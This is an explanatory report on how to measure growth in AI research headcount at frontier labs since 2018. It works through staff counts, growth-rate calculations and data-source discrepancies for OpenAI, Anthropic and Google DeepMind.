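# Growth of AI research headcount at frontier labs and in industry since 2018

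## What counts as an AI researcher and how growth is measured

AI research headcount is the number of people whose main work is developing artificial intelligence models and the methods behind them. Many of these people work at frontier labs, which are companies or company divisions that train general-purpose AI models that are among the best available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs have hired quickly since 2018, but it is less clear whether growth sped up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. No public source counts researchers directly over the whole period, so any estimate has to rely on substitutes such as staff totals, lists of paper authors and job advertisements.

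Researcher headcount matters because people are one of the inputs to AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names computing power ("compute"), algorithmic advances and data as the drivers, and estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5x a year. Researchers produce the algorithmic advances and use a good deal of compute for experiments. Both researchers and compute require funding.

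The research group Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) and found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of them. The acceleration came around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024 on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, so the ratio is about 2.3. If the faster trend also had 2.3 times as many researchers behind it, progress per researcher would be the same on both trends, and hiring alone could explain the difference. If the number of researchers grew by much less, other factors contributed, perhaps compute or AI systems doing part of the research.

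Economists also need the growth rate of researchers to estimate the return to AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates this return by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, so an error in researcher growth makes the estimate wrong too. How much an extra researcher adds is a separate problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) allows for parallel efforts that duplicate each other, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gets opposite answers from two models on whether labor can substitute for compute.

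### Who counts

Total headcount is everyone a company or division employs, including sales, legal and support staff. Technical staff are the engineers and scientists, including those who build products or keep servers running. Research headcount covers only the employees whose main work is developing AI models and methods, including research engineers, who write the code for experiments and training runs.

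These can grow at very different rates inside one company. Take an invented lab that starts out doing almost nothing but research and then begins to sell a product:

| | End of 2020 | End of 2024 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total headcount | 100 | 1,600 | 2.0x |
| Technical staff | 80 | 840 | 1.8x |
| Research headcount | 60 | 304 | 1.5x |

A journalist would most likely report the top row, but much of that growth came from product engineers and go-to-market roles (selling the product and helping customers use it). The research share of staff fell from 60% to 19%, a factor of 0.75 a year, and 2.0 × 0.75 gives the 1.5x in the bottom row. Growth in total headcount is therefore a good stand-in for research growth only while the research share stays constant, but we don't need to know what that share is. Cunningham and colleagues list this as a weakness of the existing data and would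 like labs to publish staff numbers split by seniority and between researchers and engineers.

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international standard for statistics on research and development (R&D), defines researchers as professionals engaged in the "conception or creation of new knowledge". The definition depends on what a person does, which is hard to judge from outside a company. Job title, degree and seniority may help a statistician guess, but none is enough alone. Managers who plan the scientific side of a project count as researchers. People who prepare computer programs or run experiments, normally under a researcher's supervision, count as technicians.

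Research and engineering are hard to separate in AI, where writing the program is often much of the research. An early version of Anthropic's *Join the team* page said that all the company's papers had engineers among their authors, often as first author, and that research and engineering hires shared the title "Member of Technical Staff". A later version, *Shape how AI meets the world*, still says that engineers do lots of research and researchers do lots of engineering. It is therefore hard to count the company's researchers from job titles, and including research engineers in research headcount makes more sense than excluding them.

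Analysts usually use research headcount to approximate research labor, the amount of research work done in a year, but headcount doesn't account for how much time each person spends on research. For comparisons between countries, the OECD prefers full-time equivalents, which count someone who spends half the working year on R&D as 0.5 instead of 1. By convention, nobody can count for more than 1.0, so full-time equivalents would still miss the extra work if researchers started working longer hours after 2022.

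Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI companies and looks for counts of full-time, permanent staff, which leaves out part-time data contractors. For a company such as Google, it uses the main AI division. The count includes recruiters at OpenAI but may exclude Google recruiters who hire for the AI division, as well as Google employees who do AI research outside it. Headcounts at standalone labs and at labs inside larger companies are therefore not strictly comparable. Growth rates are less affected, as long as the same groups are counted each time.

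The definition matters even more when counting AI workers across the whole economy. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, separates people who build AI systems from people who use AI tools in other jobs and from workers whose tasks AI might change. Many counts of the "AI workforce" combine all three. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) uses the narrow definition and estimates that the United States has about 519,000 AI development workers. CSET's older method, which included whole occupations, gives nearly 28 million for the same country and time. Even the smaller figure covers far more than researchers, since it includes data engineers and some project managers.

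### Stocks, flows and growth rates

A stock is the number of people employed on a given date, and a flow is the number who join or leave over a period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *JOLTS Frequently Asked Questions*, which explains the main US survey of job openings and turnover, treats hires and separations as flows and subtracts separations from hires to get the implied change in employment. A lab that begins the year with 200 researchers, hires 120 and loses 20 ends it with 300.

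Confusing the number of researchers added each year with the growth rate leads to wrong conclusions about speed. If a lab with 200 researchers adds a net 100 every year, its headcount rises to 300, 400 and then 500, but its annual growth rate falls from 50% to 33% and then 25%. A record year for hiring can also be a year of slower growth if the lab is already large.

The annual growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year:

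$$g = \left(\frac{\text{end}}{\text{start}}\right)^{1/\text{years}}$$

A factor of 2x means the quantity doubles and 1.5x means it grows by half. The doubling time, in years, follows from it:

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln g}$$

Now take a second invented lab, with 50 researchers at the end of 2018, 200 at the end of 2022 and 1,600 at the end of 2025. Over all seven years the growth factor is (1,600/50)^(1/7), or about 1.64x, with a doubling time of 1.4 years. Splitting the series at the end of 2022 gives a different picture. Before that date the factor is (200/50)^(1/4), about 1.41x, and the number doubles every two years. Afterwards it is (1,600/200)^(1/3), exactly 2x, and the number doubles every year. The seven-year average describes neither period. (Economists often report ln *g* itself, in log points, which here would be 0.35 before and 0.69 after.)

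This lab has a growth break, a date after which a series grows at a lastingly different rate. It helps to set it beside a lab that has none and simply keeps growing at 1.41x:

| End of year | Steady growth | Added in year | With a break | Added in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 50 | | 50 | |
| 2019 | 71 | 21 | 71 | 21 |
| 2020 | 100 | 29 | 100 | 29 |
| 2021 | 141 | 41 | 141 | 41 |
| 2022 | 200 | 59 | 200 | 59 |
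| 2023 | 283 | 83 | 400 | 200 |
| 2024 | 400 | 117 | 800 | 400 |
| 2025 | 566 | 166 | 1,600 | 800 |

The steady lab adds 150 people in the four years to the end of 2022 and 366 in the three years after, even though its growth rate stays the same. Exponential growth adds a fixed percentage of a growing number, so the yearly additions grow too. On a chart with a linear scale, the lab's line bends upward, and a reader who knows when ChatGPT came out could easily mistake this for a takeoff. Larger yearly additions after 2022 are therefore not evidence that the growth rate changed.

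A logarithmic scale removes the illusion. On such a scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 50 to 100 takes up as much room as the step from 200 to 400. If a number starts at *N*₀ and multiplies by *g* every year, then after *t* years

$$\ln N_t = \ln N_0 + t \ln g$$

which is the equation of a straight line with slope ln *g*. The steady lab is a straight line from 2018 to 2025, and the other lab's line turns steeper at the end of 2022.

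A one-off jump raises headcount once, after which growth returns to its earlier rate. A merger like that of Google's DeepMind and Google Brain units can raise a division's headcount without increasing the total number of researchers. Someone who compares only the year before the jump with the year after will mistake it for a break, so the definition requires a *lasting* change.

### Three traps

A small team can have a high growth factor while adding few people. A team that goes from 5 people to 20 has quadrupled by adding 15. According to the news outlet The Information, Anthropic's staff rose from 85 to 300 in 2023, while OpenAI's rose from 375 to 770. Anthropic grew about 3.5x and OpenAI about 2.1x, but OpenAI added nearly twice as many people. Averaging the growth factors of several labs gives the smallest lab as much weight as the largest. Computing one growth factor from the labs' combined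 staff avoids this.

Firms that did not exist before 2022 have no earlier growth rate, and a young firm's growth nearly always looks very fast in its first years. New firms can also distort totals in either direction. If two old labs have 300 researchers each and a new lab hires 100 people away from them, the field still has 600 researchers. A chart of the new lab alone would show rapid growth, and a chart of the two old labs would show a decline to 500. Only a total across all the firms that exist at each date is accurate, and even that total overstates growth if the new lab recruits from universities or from companies outside the sample, because those recruits were often AI researchers already.

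The comparison depends on the growth rate before 2022, which is unreliable when there are too few early data points. The second invented lab's rate of 1.41x a year up to 2022 is based on only two counts. If the true number for 2018 were 70 instead of 50, for example because the source left out some research engineers, the early rate would fall to 1.30x. If it were 35, the rate would be 1.55x. Epoch AI had a similar difficulty when measuring AI capabilities. It fitted several curves to each series, some with a change of pace and some without, and checked how well each predicted later data not used in the fit. Each curve needed at least four or five initial points. On the one measure that showed no acceleration, the group had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and cautioned that this left little statistical power to detect a break. Many staff series also have only a few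 points before 2022.

### Kinds of evidence

Company staff counts are the most direct evidence, but they are available only for scattered dates. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) grades each count by the credibility of its source, from official disclosures down to uncertain reports. Estimates of the share of staff who do research convert these totals into research headcount. Databases of papers give the number of unique authors each year and reach back well before 2018. Surveys of new PhDs record how many enter industry. Economic models use the growth of research labor as an input, so building them has required estimates of it too. Job postings cover far more companies than staff counts do, but they show intentions to hire rather than actual hires. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) points out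 that a single listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten, or none.

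## Staff counts at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had around 100 employees in March 2019, 375 in February 2023 and 4,500 in March 2026. Its staff grew about 1.4x a year until early 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and has grown about 2.2x a year since. Anthropic has grown faster, at about 3x a year since the start of 2023, but it was founded only in 2021, so it has no earlier trend for comparison. These figures count all staff, not only researchers. Counts of OpenAI's staff before 2023 are few and rough, so the size of its speed-up is uncertain.

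### OpenAI's counts

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and US nonprofits have to make their tax returns public. The New York Times reported in 2018 that OpenAI's return listed 52 employees for 2016. The return covers everyone who received wages during the calendar year, including people who left partway through, so the figure is probably a little higher than the number of staff on any one day.

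In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, which by then employed around 100 people. The nonprofit's later returns leave out these employees, so they aren't useful for counting OpenAI's staff. None of the counts is from 2018, but a steady growth rate between the 2016 and 2019 figures would put the staff at about 75 at the start of 2018 and 95 at the end.

| Date | Total headcount | Kind of source |
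|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 52 | Legal filing (tax return, as the press reported it) |
| March 2019 | About 100 | Company statement |
| 2021 | About 300 | Loose estimate, dated only to the year |
| February 2023 | 375 | Press report |
| November 2023 | 770 | Press report |
| September 2025 | About 7,400 | Market-research estimate |
| March 2026 | 4,500 | Press report |

The latest figure comes from the Financial Times, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). The Financial Times attributed it to two people with knowledge of the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. OpenAI was still a private company and had no duty to publish a count.

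The 7,400 and 4,500 figures for OpenAI cannot belong to the same series. If both were right, OpenAI would have lost about 40% of its staff in six months, just before it planned to hire thousands more. Market-research firms and journalists evidently count different things, or one group is wrong. The growth rates below exclude the 7,400 figure, and the comparison with Anthropic's figures helps explain why.

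### The rise in 2023

The Information dated its first count for OpenAI, 375, to February 2023. News coverage gave the same total as its second count, 770, in November 2023, when more than 700 employees threatened to leave with Sam Altman, the chief executive the board had just dismissed. So we use a period of about nine months to calculate the annual growth factor.

Over those nine months the staff multiplied by 770/375, or 2.05. A year is 12/9 times as long, so the annual factor is

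$$\left(\frac{770}{375}\right)^{12/9} = 2.05^{1.33} \approx 2.6$$

The exact day in February makes some difference. Counting from February 1 to November 20 gives 2.5x, and counting from February 28 gives 2.7x.

OpenAI did not keep up this pace. Its staff grew by a factor of 2.1 a year, from 770 in November 2023 to 4,500 in March 2026. Using the 2023 rate for the whole period after ChatGPT would overstate the company's later growth, because 2023 was the year it first had a mass-market product to staff.

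Younger companies with less funding were growing at similar rates that year. The Information also reported that Cohere, which develops language models, grew from 150 to 275 people, and Synthesia, a video-generation company, from 139 to 300. Synthesia had raised $156 million and OpenAI $11 billion, yet both roughly doubled their staff. Together, the four companies grew from 749 people to 1,645, or 2.2x in less than a year. This looks like a hiring boom across AI start-ups, but the figures all start in 2023, so they don't show whether these firms had been growing more slowly before.

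### OpenAI before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the nearest staff count is the 375 of February 2023. Some of those people may have joined in the rush of the first two months, which would make the earlier growth rate slightly too high. With that count as the dividing line, the two rates are

$$\left(\frac{375}{100}\right)^{1/3.9} \approx 1.4 \qquad \left(\frac{4{,}500}{375}\right)^{1/3.1} \approx 2.2$$

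OpenAI's staff doubled about every two years in the first period and about every ten months in the second. If it had kept growing at 1.4x a year, OpenAI would have had about 1,060 employees in March 2026 instead of 4,500.

The first calculation uses a round number, the 100 employees OpenAI stated for March 2019, but an error in that count can't account for the difference between the early growth rate and the later 2.2x. To have grown at 2.2x all along, OpenAI would have to have had only 16 employees in March 2019, and it had 52 on its payroll three years earlier. Even if the true 2019 figure were 50, half of what OpenAI stated, the early rate would be 1.7x.

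A more serious problem is that growth between the two dates may have been uneven. If OpenAI had about 300 people in 2021, it tripled in roughly two years and then added only 75 more by February 2023. The 1.4x would then be an average of fast growth and a near-standstill, and the later acceleration might be partly a recovery from the standstill. The 2021 estimate has no month, so the table includes three possible dates for it.

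| If OpenAI reached 300 in | Growth from March 2019 to that date | From that date to February 2023 | From that date to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 1.8x | 1.1x | 1.7x |
| July 2021 | 1.6x | 1.1x | 1.8x |
| December 2021 | 1.5x | 1.2x | 1.9x |

Excluding the slow stretch in this table, OpenAI's growth rate rose from between 1.5x and 1.8x before that stretch to 2.2x since February 2023. This is a much smaller increase than the move from 1.4x to 2.2x.

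The last column measures growth from the start of the pause to 2026, treating the fast hiring after 2022 as making up for the pause. With the middle date, growth barely changed, from 1.6x a year before the pause to 1.8x a year over this period. With the earliest date, it fell from 1.8x to 1.7x. On this view, OpenAI returned to roughly its earlier path, and ChatGPT's release changed little over the long run.

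That view depends heavily on the estimate of 300 people in July 2021, which is the weakest in the series. If OpenAI had only 200 people at that point, it grew 1.35x a year before that date and about 1.5x a year from then until February 2023. In that case growth never paused, and the later jump to 2.2x was an acceleration.

OpenAI's staff has almost certainly grown faster since early 2023 than it did on average over the four years before that. It is unclear whether it has also grown faster than in 2019 and 2020. A payroll figure from a known month in 2020 or 2021 would help answer that more than any number of new counts from 2026.

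### Anthropic's counts

The most reliable staff count for either company is Anthropic's figure of 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Nusca (2026), in *What Anthropic's IPO prospectus reveals*, took it from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law required before the company sold shares to the public that year. Investors can sue a company that misstates a material fact in this document.

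| Date | Total headcount | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 founders | Legal filing |
| Start of 2023 | 85 | Press report |
| Late 2023 | 300 | Press report |
| November 2024 | 950 | Company statement |
| 2025, probably early in the year | 1,097 | Market-research estimate |
| September 2025 | About 2,300 | Market-research estimate |
| End of September 2026 | 5,300 | Legal filing |

The 950 figure comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, he said in November 2024 that the team had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year. His starting figure fits well with the 300 that The Information gave for late 2023, although the two sources are a year apart and of different kinds.

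The same profile puts Anthropic at 1,097 employees in 2025, up 471% since 2022. That increase implies 192 employees in 2022 (1,097 divided by 5.71), more than twice the 85 that The Information reported for the start of 2023. The 1,097 itself is plausible for January or February 2025, a couple of months after Amodei's figure of 950.

Anthropic's estimated growth rate depends a good deal on whether the starting headcount is 85 or 192. Headcount grew 3.0x a year from 85 at the start of 2023 to 5,300 in September 2026. Measured from 192 in the middle of 2022 to the same end point, it grew 2.2x a year, which is about OpenAI's rate. The figure of 85 is more reliable because The Information's reporter obtained it while charting the company's organization, and it is consistent with the figure of 300 for the end of 2023.

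Using the press and company figures up to 2024 and the filing for 2026, growth in each period was:

| Period | Start | End | Growth per year | People added per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 85 | 300 | 3.5x | About 215 |
| Late 2023 to November 2024 | 300 | 950 | At least 3.2x | At least 650 |
| November 2024 to September 2026 | 950 | 5,300 | 2.5x | About 2,300 |

These counts cannot show a break in growth at the end of 2022. Anthropic was less than two years old when ChatGPT came out, and its growth rate for those first two years depends on the starting size chosen. Growing from seven founders in early 2021 to 85 employees two years later is 3.5x a year. Starting a few months later, when the company might have had 20 people, and still allowing two years gives 2.1x. Anthropic's growth in 2023 would look like a continuation of the first rate but a sharp acceleration from the second.

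Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the two companies compete for many of the same people, so it makes sense to count their staffs together. Together they had about 100 people in March 2019, all of them at OpenAI, and 460 at the start of 2023. If Anthropic grew steadily between its last two reliable counts, it had about 3,300 employees in March 2026, bringing the combined total to 7,800. Combined staff therefore grew 1.5x a year before the start of 2023 and 2.5x a year after. Adding Anthropic to OpenAI's count raises both growth rates but leaves the ratio between them nearly the same.

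### Press counts against market research

Most published growth rates for the two companies are based on one of two sources, which give different results. The first is Epoch AI's company database, launched in September 2025 with *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). The second is market-research firms such as RocketReach, PitchBook and LeadIQ, which sell size estimates for many thousands of companies.

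Epoch AI takes its staff counts from company disclosures, statements by executives and staff, and established news outlets, which usually get them from insiders or internal documents. It avoids proprietary databases because it wants a free resource whose sources anyone can check. It rates each entry "Confident" or "Likely" based on the source and on how specific the report is.

The group acknowledges that this method has limits. Companies sometimes make false claims despite the legal risk, and journalists catch only some of them. Companies also differ in what they outsource. A lab that employs its own customer-support staff will look bigger than one that pays a contractor for the same work, and a lab that brings such work in-house will appear to grow without any more people working on its products. Another difficulty is that press counts appear when a company is in the news. OpenAI has two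 counts for 2023 partly because its sudden fame, and then its boardroom crisis, led reporters to ask about its size.

An exponential trend fitted to Epoch AI's press-based counts, as they stood in autumn 2025, shows staff growing 1.7x a year at OpenAI and 3x at Anthropic. A trend based mainly on market-research estimates gives 2.0x for OpenAI, 2.4x for Anthropic and 1.4x for Google DeepMind. The market-research trend is therefore faster than the press-based one for OpenAI but slower for Anthropic, so neither source gives consistently higher growth.

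The two kinds of count give different growth rates because the gaps between them changed over time. For OpenAI, the market-research figures were similar to the press counts until the end of 2023 and about twice as high after that, so a line through them is steeper. For Anthropic, the market-research figures started out higher than the press counts, and the two then converged. A series that starts too high and ends about right shows too little growth, and the 192 employees that Contrary Research's percentage implies for 2022 would have this effect.

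Imprecise dates make the growth estimates more uncertain. Some market-research figures give only a year, so anyone fitting a trend has to choose a date within that year, usually the middle. Choosing a different date can change the annual growth factor by as much as 0.4, more than the difference between 1.7x and 2.0x.

The 1.7x for OpenAI is also lower than the company's growth of 2.2x a year since February 2023. The two rates are consistent if the fitted line also covers the slower early years. OpenAI grew from about 100 people in March 2019 to 4,500 in March 2026, an average of 1.7x a year. That average includes the slower years, so it understates recent growth.

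#### Why the market-research figures run high

These firms don't publish their methods, so outsiders can't be certain why their estimates of OpenAI's staff are so much larger. The firms probably combine news reports, surveys and LinkedIn profiles. Profiles could inflate a count because contractors may list OpenAI as their employer, former staff may not update their pages, and some users may claim a connection they never had.

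All of these would get worse as a company became famous. That could explain why the gap opened for OpenAI after the end of 2023, when ChatGPT had already made it famous, but not why the gap closed for Anthropic, which became famous too. One possible explanation is that OpenAI used far more outside contractors, whom Epoch AI tries to leave out. If so, the market-research figures may be a fair count of people who do some work for OpenAI but a poor count of its employees.

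Data firms have a reason to be accurate because they lose customers if their numbers are bad, and news outlets avoid printing figures they can't stand behind. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned against relying on the higher numbers, and his warning is some evidence against them because he can see the company from the inside.

The counts from 2026 allow a better test, since both trends date from 2025. Extending each one forward gives a prediction to set beside the later figure:

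| | Market-research trend | Press trend | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 10,600 | 3,700 | 4,500 |
| Anthropic, end of September 2026 | 5,700 | 6,100 | 5,300 |

For OpenAI, the market-research trend was too high by a factor of more than two. For Anthropic, both trends came within about 15% of the number in the legal filing, and the market-research trend was slightly closer. This suggests that data firms don't overstate headcount at every AI company.

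The OpenAI comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the later count is also a press report and might share any error in the earlier ones. Still, the Financial Times's sources described a plan to expand to 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, which would make no sense if OpenAI already had 10,600. Unless those sources were badly wrong about both the current size and the target, the press series is the one to use for OpenAI.

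The press trend underestimated OpenAI's headcount by about 800 people, as we would expect if the company was growing more than 2x a year while the fitted line rose 1.7x a year.

### Hiring in 2026

OpenAI plans to add 3,500 people between late March and the end of December 2026. Its headcount would grow at an annual rate of 2.1x, the same as its average since November 2023. To reach the target, the company would need to add about 370 people a month, net of departures, up from about 130 a month between November 2023 and March 2026.

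OpenAI may miss its target, and a shortfall would noticeably lower its growth rate. If it finished the year with 6,500 employees, it would still have added 2,000 people in nine months, but its annual growth rate would have dropped to 1.6x. According to Engadget, the new jobs cover product development, engineering, research and sales, and include specialists in "technical ambassadorship" who help businesses use the company's tools. Total headcount could therefore double without research headcount doubling.

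Anthropic's staff growth has slowed from about 3.5x a year in 2023 to 2.5x a year since November 2024. The slowdown was partly deliberate. Amodei said in November 2024 that the company had slowed hiring to keep standards up, and summed up the policy as "talent density beats talent mass", according to Contrary Research. Even at the slower rate, Anthropic added over 4,300 people in less than two years, compared with 865 in the previous two.

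It is harder to tell whether growth slowed further during the last of those years. Market research suggests Anthropic had 2,300 employees in September 2025, which would mean it grew 2.3x over the following twelve months, a further slowdown. The trend in press reports puts the September figure nearer 2,000, which would mean growth of about 2.6x and no further slowdown. The evidence does not strongly favor either estimate.

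There is one other way to get at the recent rate, which is to ask how long employees have been at the company. The investor Paul Kedrosky puts the median at about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If nobody ever left, half the staff having arrived in the past nine months would mean that the company had doubled in nine months, or grown 2.5x a year. People do leave, and replacing them brings in newcomers without adding to the total. When headcount grows at a steady rate *r* and staff leave at a steady rate *d*, both in log points a year, the median time at the company is

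$$m = \frac{\ln 2}{r + d}$$

With a median of nine months, *r* + *d* is 0.92. If a tenth of the staff leaves each year, *d* is about 0.11 and growth is 2.3x instead of 2.5x. Both figures are compatible with the headcount series. But Kedrosky's number is an outsider's estimate, and if it came from the same published headcounts, the agreement adds no evidence.

Money is unlikely to limit Anthropic's hiring. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month, or about $6.4 billion a year for 5,300 people. Doubling the staff at the same cost per person would add the same amount again. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reported that the company held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It spent $5.6 billion on compute in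 the second quarter.

Revenue has grown much faster than staff. Nusca gave revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up 1,300% from a year earlier. That is a 14-fold increase, while staff grew less than threefold. Fried put revenue per employee at $6.6 million, close to the $7.2 million at the chip designer Nvidia. That calculation divides a full year of revenue by the most recently reported headcount, which understates revenue per employee at a company that more than doubles its staff in a year. Dividing by the average staff over the year, about 3,500 if growth was steady, would give around $10 million.

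Anthropic could afford to hire much faster than it does. Its hiring is more likely limited by the number of suitable people and by how many newcomers a company can train when half its employees have been there for less than a year. Those limits tighten as the company grows. If its headcount kept tripling every year, Anthropic would have more than 400,000 employees in September 2030, nearly twice as many as Microsoft had in 2025. Growth at that rate has to end well before then, even if nothing goes wrong.

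Anthropic's next firm headcount should come soon. The company was public by late November 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), and US public companies normally state their staff size in their annual reports. If Anthropic has kept growing at 2.5x a year, it will have about 6,700 employees at the end of December. A count of 6,000 would mean that growth had slowed to 1.6x a year.

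## Staff counts at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese labs

Google DeepMind had about 5,600 employees in March 2025. Most estimates of its growth since 2022 or 2023 fall between 1.3x and 1.5x a year, far below the rates at OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of that growth came from Google moving existing teams into the lab. Counts for Meta's AI division, xAI and the leading Chinese labs are too few or too inconsistent to estimate a growth rate.

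Most of these labs are part of larger firms, which makes their staff harder to count. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta each publish one headcount for all their businesses. The labs also share engineers, recruiters and managers with the rest of the firm, and the firm can change which teams belong to the lab at any time.

In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced one such reorganization in August 2026. Hassabis gave up running DeepMind day to day, and his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, now reports directly to Pichai, Google's chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan (2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*) that Google was taking power away from the London lab. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. If the engineers are right, it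 will become harder to distinguish DeepMind's staff from the rest of Google's.

### DeepMind's UK accounts

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014. The original company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, still files annual accounts in Britain. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 states that other Alphabet companies directly employ its workforce. Those companies charge DeepMind for the staff, so its accounts show what the workforce cost but not how many people it contained.

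The cost figures go back further than most headcounts. The 2016 and 2017 figures come from eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London* (2019), and the 2018 and 2019 figures come from The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*. The rest come directly from the accounts.

| Year | Staff costs (£ million) | Growth per year since previous figure |
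|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 105 | |
| 2017 | 200 | 1.9x |
| 2018 | 398 | 2.0x |
| 2019 | 468 | 1.2x |
| 2021 | 969 | 1.4x |
| 2022 | 595 | 0.6x |
| 2023 | 826 | 1.4x |
| 2024 | 1,012 | 1.2x |

Whether growth in staff costs appears to speed up or slow down depends on where we split the series. Splitting it at 2022 suggests a modest acceleration after ChatGPT, from 1.1x a year between 2018 and 2022 to 1.3x a year between 2022 and 2024. If we split it at 2021 instead, growth slows, with costs rising 1.3x a year from 2018 to 2021 and only 4% in total from 2021 to 2024.

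The difference comes entirely from 2022, when DeepMind recorded a 39% fall in staff costs. It is very unlikely that two-fifths of the staff left, so staff costs are a poor guide to headcount. Cheaper stock awards may explain some of the drop, because Google pays its employees partly in shares and Alphabet's share price fell sharply that year.

DeepMind's wage bill is also an unreliable guide to its headcount in the earlier years. DeepMind had about 350 employees in December 2016 and over 700 a year later, according to Business Insider, so its wage bill and headcount both roughly doubled in 2017. The wage bill doubled again in 2018, but headcount can't have, since The Standard put it at only about 1,000 in late 2020. Headcount grew about 1.13x a year from the end of 2017 to the end of 2020, so most of the increase in the wage bill over that period must have come from higher costs per person.

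The UK company may also cover only part of the lab, since it has no branches abroad and DeepMind has staff in California as well as London. Headcount at Google's main British company doesn't supply the missing numbers. Its average fell from 7,422 in 2023 to 7,029 in 2024, according to UKTN's *Hundreds of jobs cut at Google UK, accounts reveal* (2025), while DeepMind's staff costs rose by 22%. If that company employs DeepMind's London researchers, its total doesn't show whether their number grew.

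### The merger with Google Brain

On April 20, 2023, Hassabis told staff about Google DeepMind, a new unit that combined DeepMind with Google Brain (*Announcing Google DeepMind*, 2023). Brain had been an AI research team within Google since 2011, so its researchers changed divisions but were already working on AI at Google.

Suppose DeepMind had 1,500 people on the day before the merger and Brain had 1,000. A chart labeled "DeepMind" would jump from 1,500 to 2,500 overnight, or 1.67x, although nobody had hired anyone. To remove the jump, we have to add the incoming staff to the starting figure:

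$$g = \left(\frac{\text{end}}{\text{start} + \text{incoming}}\right)^{1/\text{years}}$$

If the combined unit then grew to 3,000 within a year, the formula would give 3,000/2,500, or 1.2x. Dividing by DeepMind's 1,500 alone would give 2x.

Applying this to the real lab requires a headcount for each side at the time of the merger. The best press figures come from The Information's *Google DeepMind* (2025), a chart of the lab's management. In March 2025, the chart listed Hassabis as overseeing about 5,600 employees, up from 2,500 two years earlier. The September 2025 version still listed both numbers, so the 5,600 figure was almost six months old by then. Dating it to September would give growth of 1.4x a year instead of 1.5x.

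"Two years earlier" than March 2025 is almost exactly when the merger happened, so the 2,500 could be the headcount of the old DeepMind just before the merger or of the combined unit just after it. The table shows the growth each possibility implies from late 2020 to spring 2023 ("before") and from then until March 2025 ("after"). The sizes for Brain are assumptions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
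| No correction for the merger | 1.49x | 1.50x |
| 2,500 includes Brain, which had 500 people | 1.35x | 1.50x |
| 2,500 includes Brain, which had 1,000 people | 1.19x | 1.50x |
| 2,500 excludes Brain, which had 500 people | 1.49x | 1.37x |
| 2,500 excludes Brain, which had 1,000 people | 1.49x | 1.26x |

DeepMind appears to have grown at the same rate throughout if the two press figures are used without a correction. Growth sped up after the merger if the 2,500 includes Brain and slowed down if it doesn't, but the chart's short summary leaves out whether Brain is included.

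The 2,500 probably includes Brain. The summary gives the Gemini chatbot team as its example of the several Google teams that DeepMind added over the two years. Brain would have been the obvious team to name if it had been one of them. If the 2,500 excluded Brain, the old DeepMind would also have had to grow 2.5x in a little over two years, after growing only 1.13x a year in the previous three.

The growth rate of 1.50x a year after the merger overstates hiring, because it includes the chatbot team and the other teams that joined DeepMind. If those teams brought 500 people, DeepMind grew 1.43x a year through hiring, and if they brought 1,000, it grew 1.36x. Many of these people probably worked on products, so they may have added little to the lab's research headcount.

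The UK accounts offer a rough check. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers 2023, states that combining the teams had no impact on the company's operations. The merger should therefore have contributed little or nothing to the rise in the company's staff costs, which grew 1.3x a year from 2022 to 2024. Costs per person may also have risen, in which case headcount grew more slowly than staff costs.

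### Other estimates for DeepMind

A September 2025 estimate based on market research put DeepMind at about 6,700 employees, growing 1.4x a year. The trend is based on few data points, half from one source and the rest from media reports. The total is consistent with the press figure of 5,600 in March, which would grow to about 6,600 by September at that rate. But the estimate may have used the same press figure, so this isn't independent confirmation.

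Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 4,013 employees in March 2026, up from 1,917 in 2023. Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, attributes these people to DeepMind Technologies Limited. That company's directors say it doesn't employ its workforce directly, so the figure can't be a payroll count. It may leave out people who list Google as their employer, which would explain why it is so far below the press figure from a year earlier.

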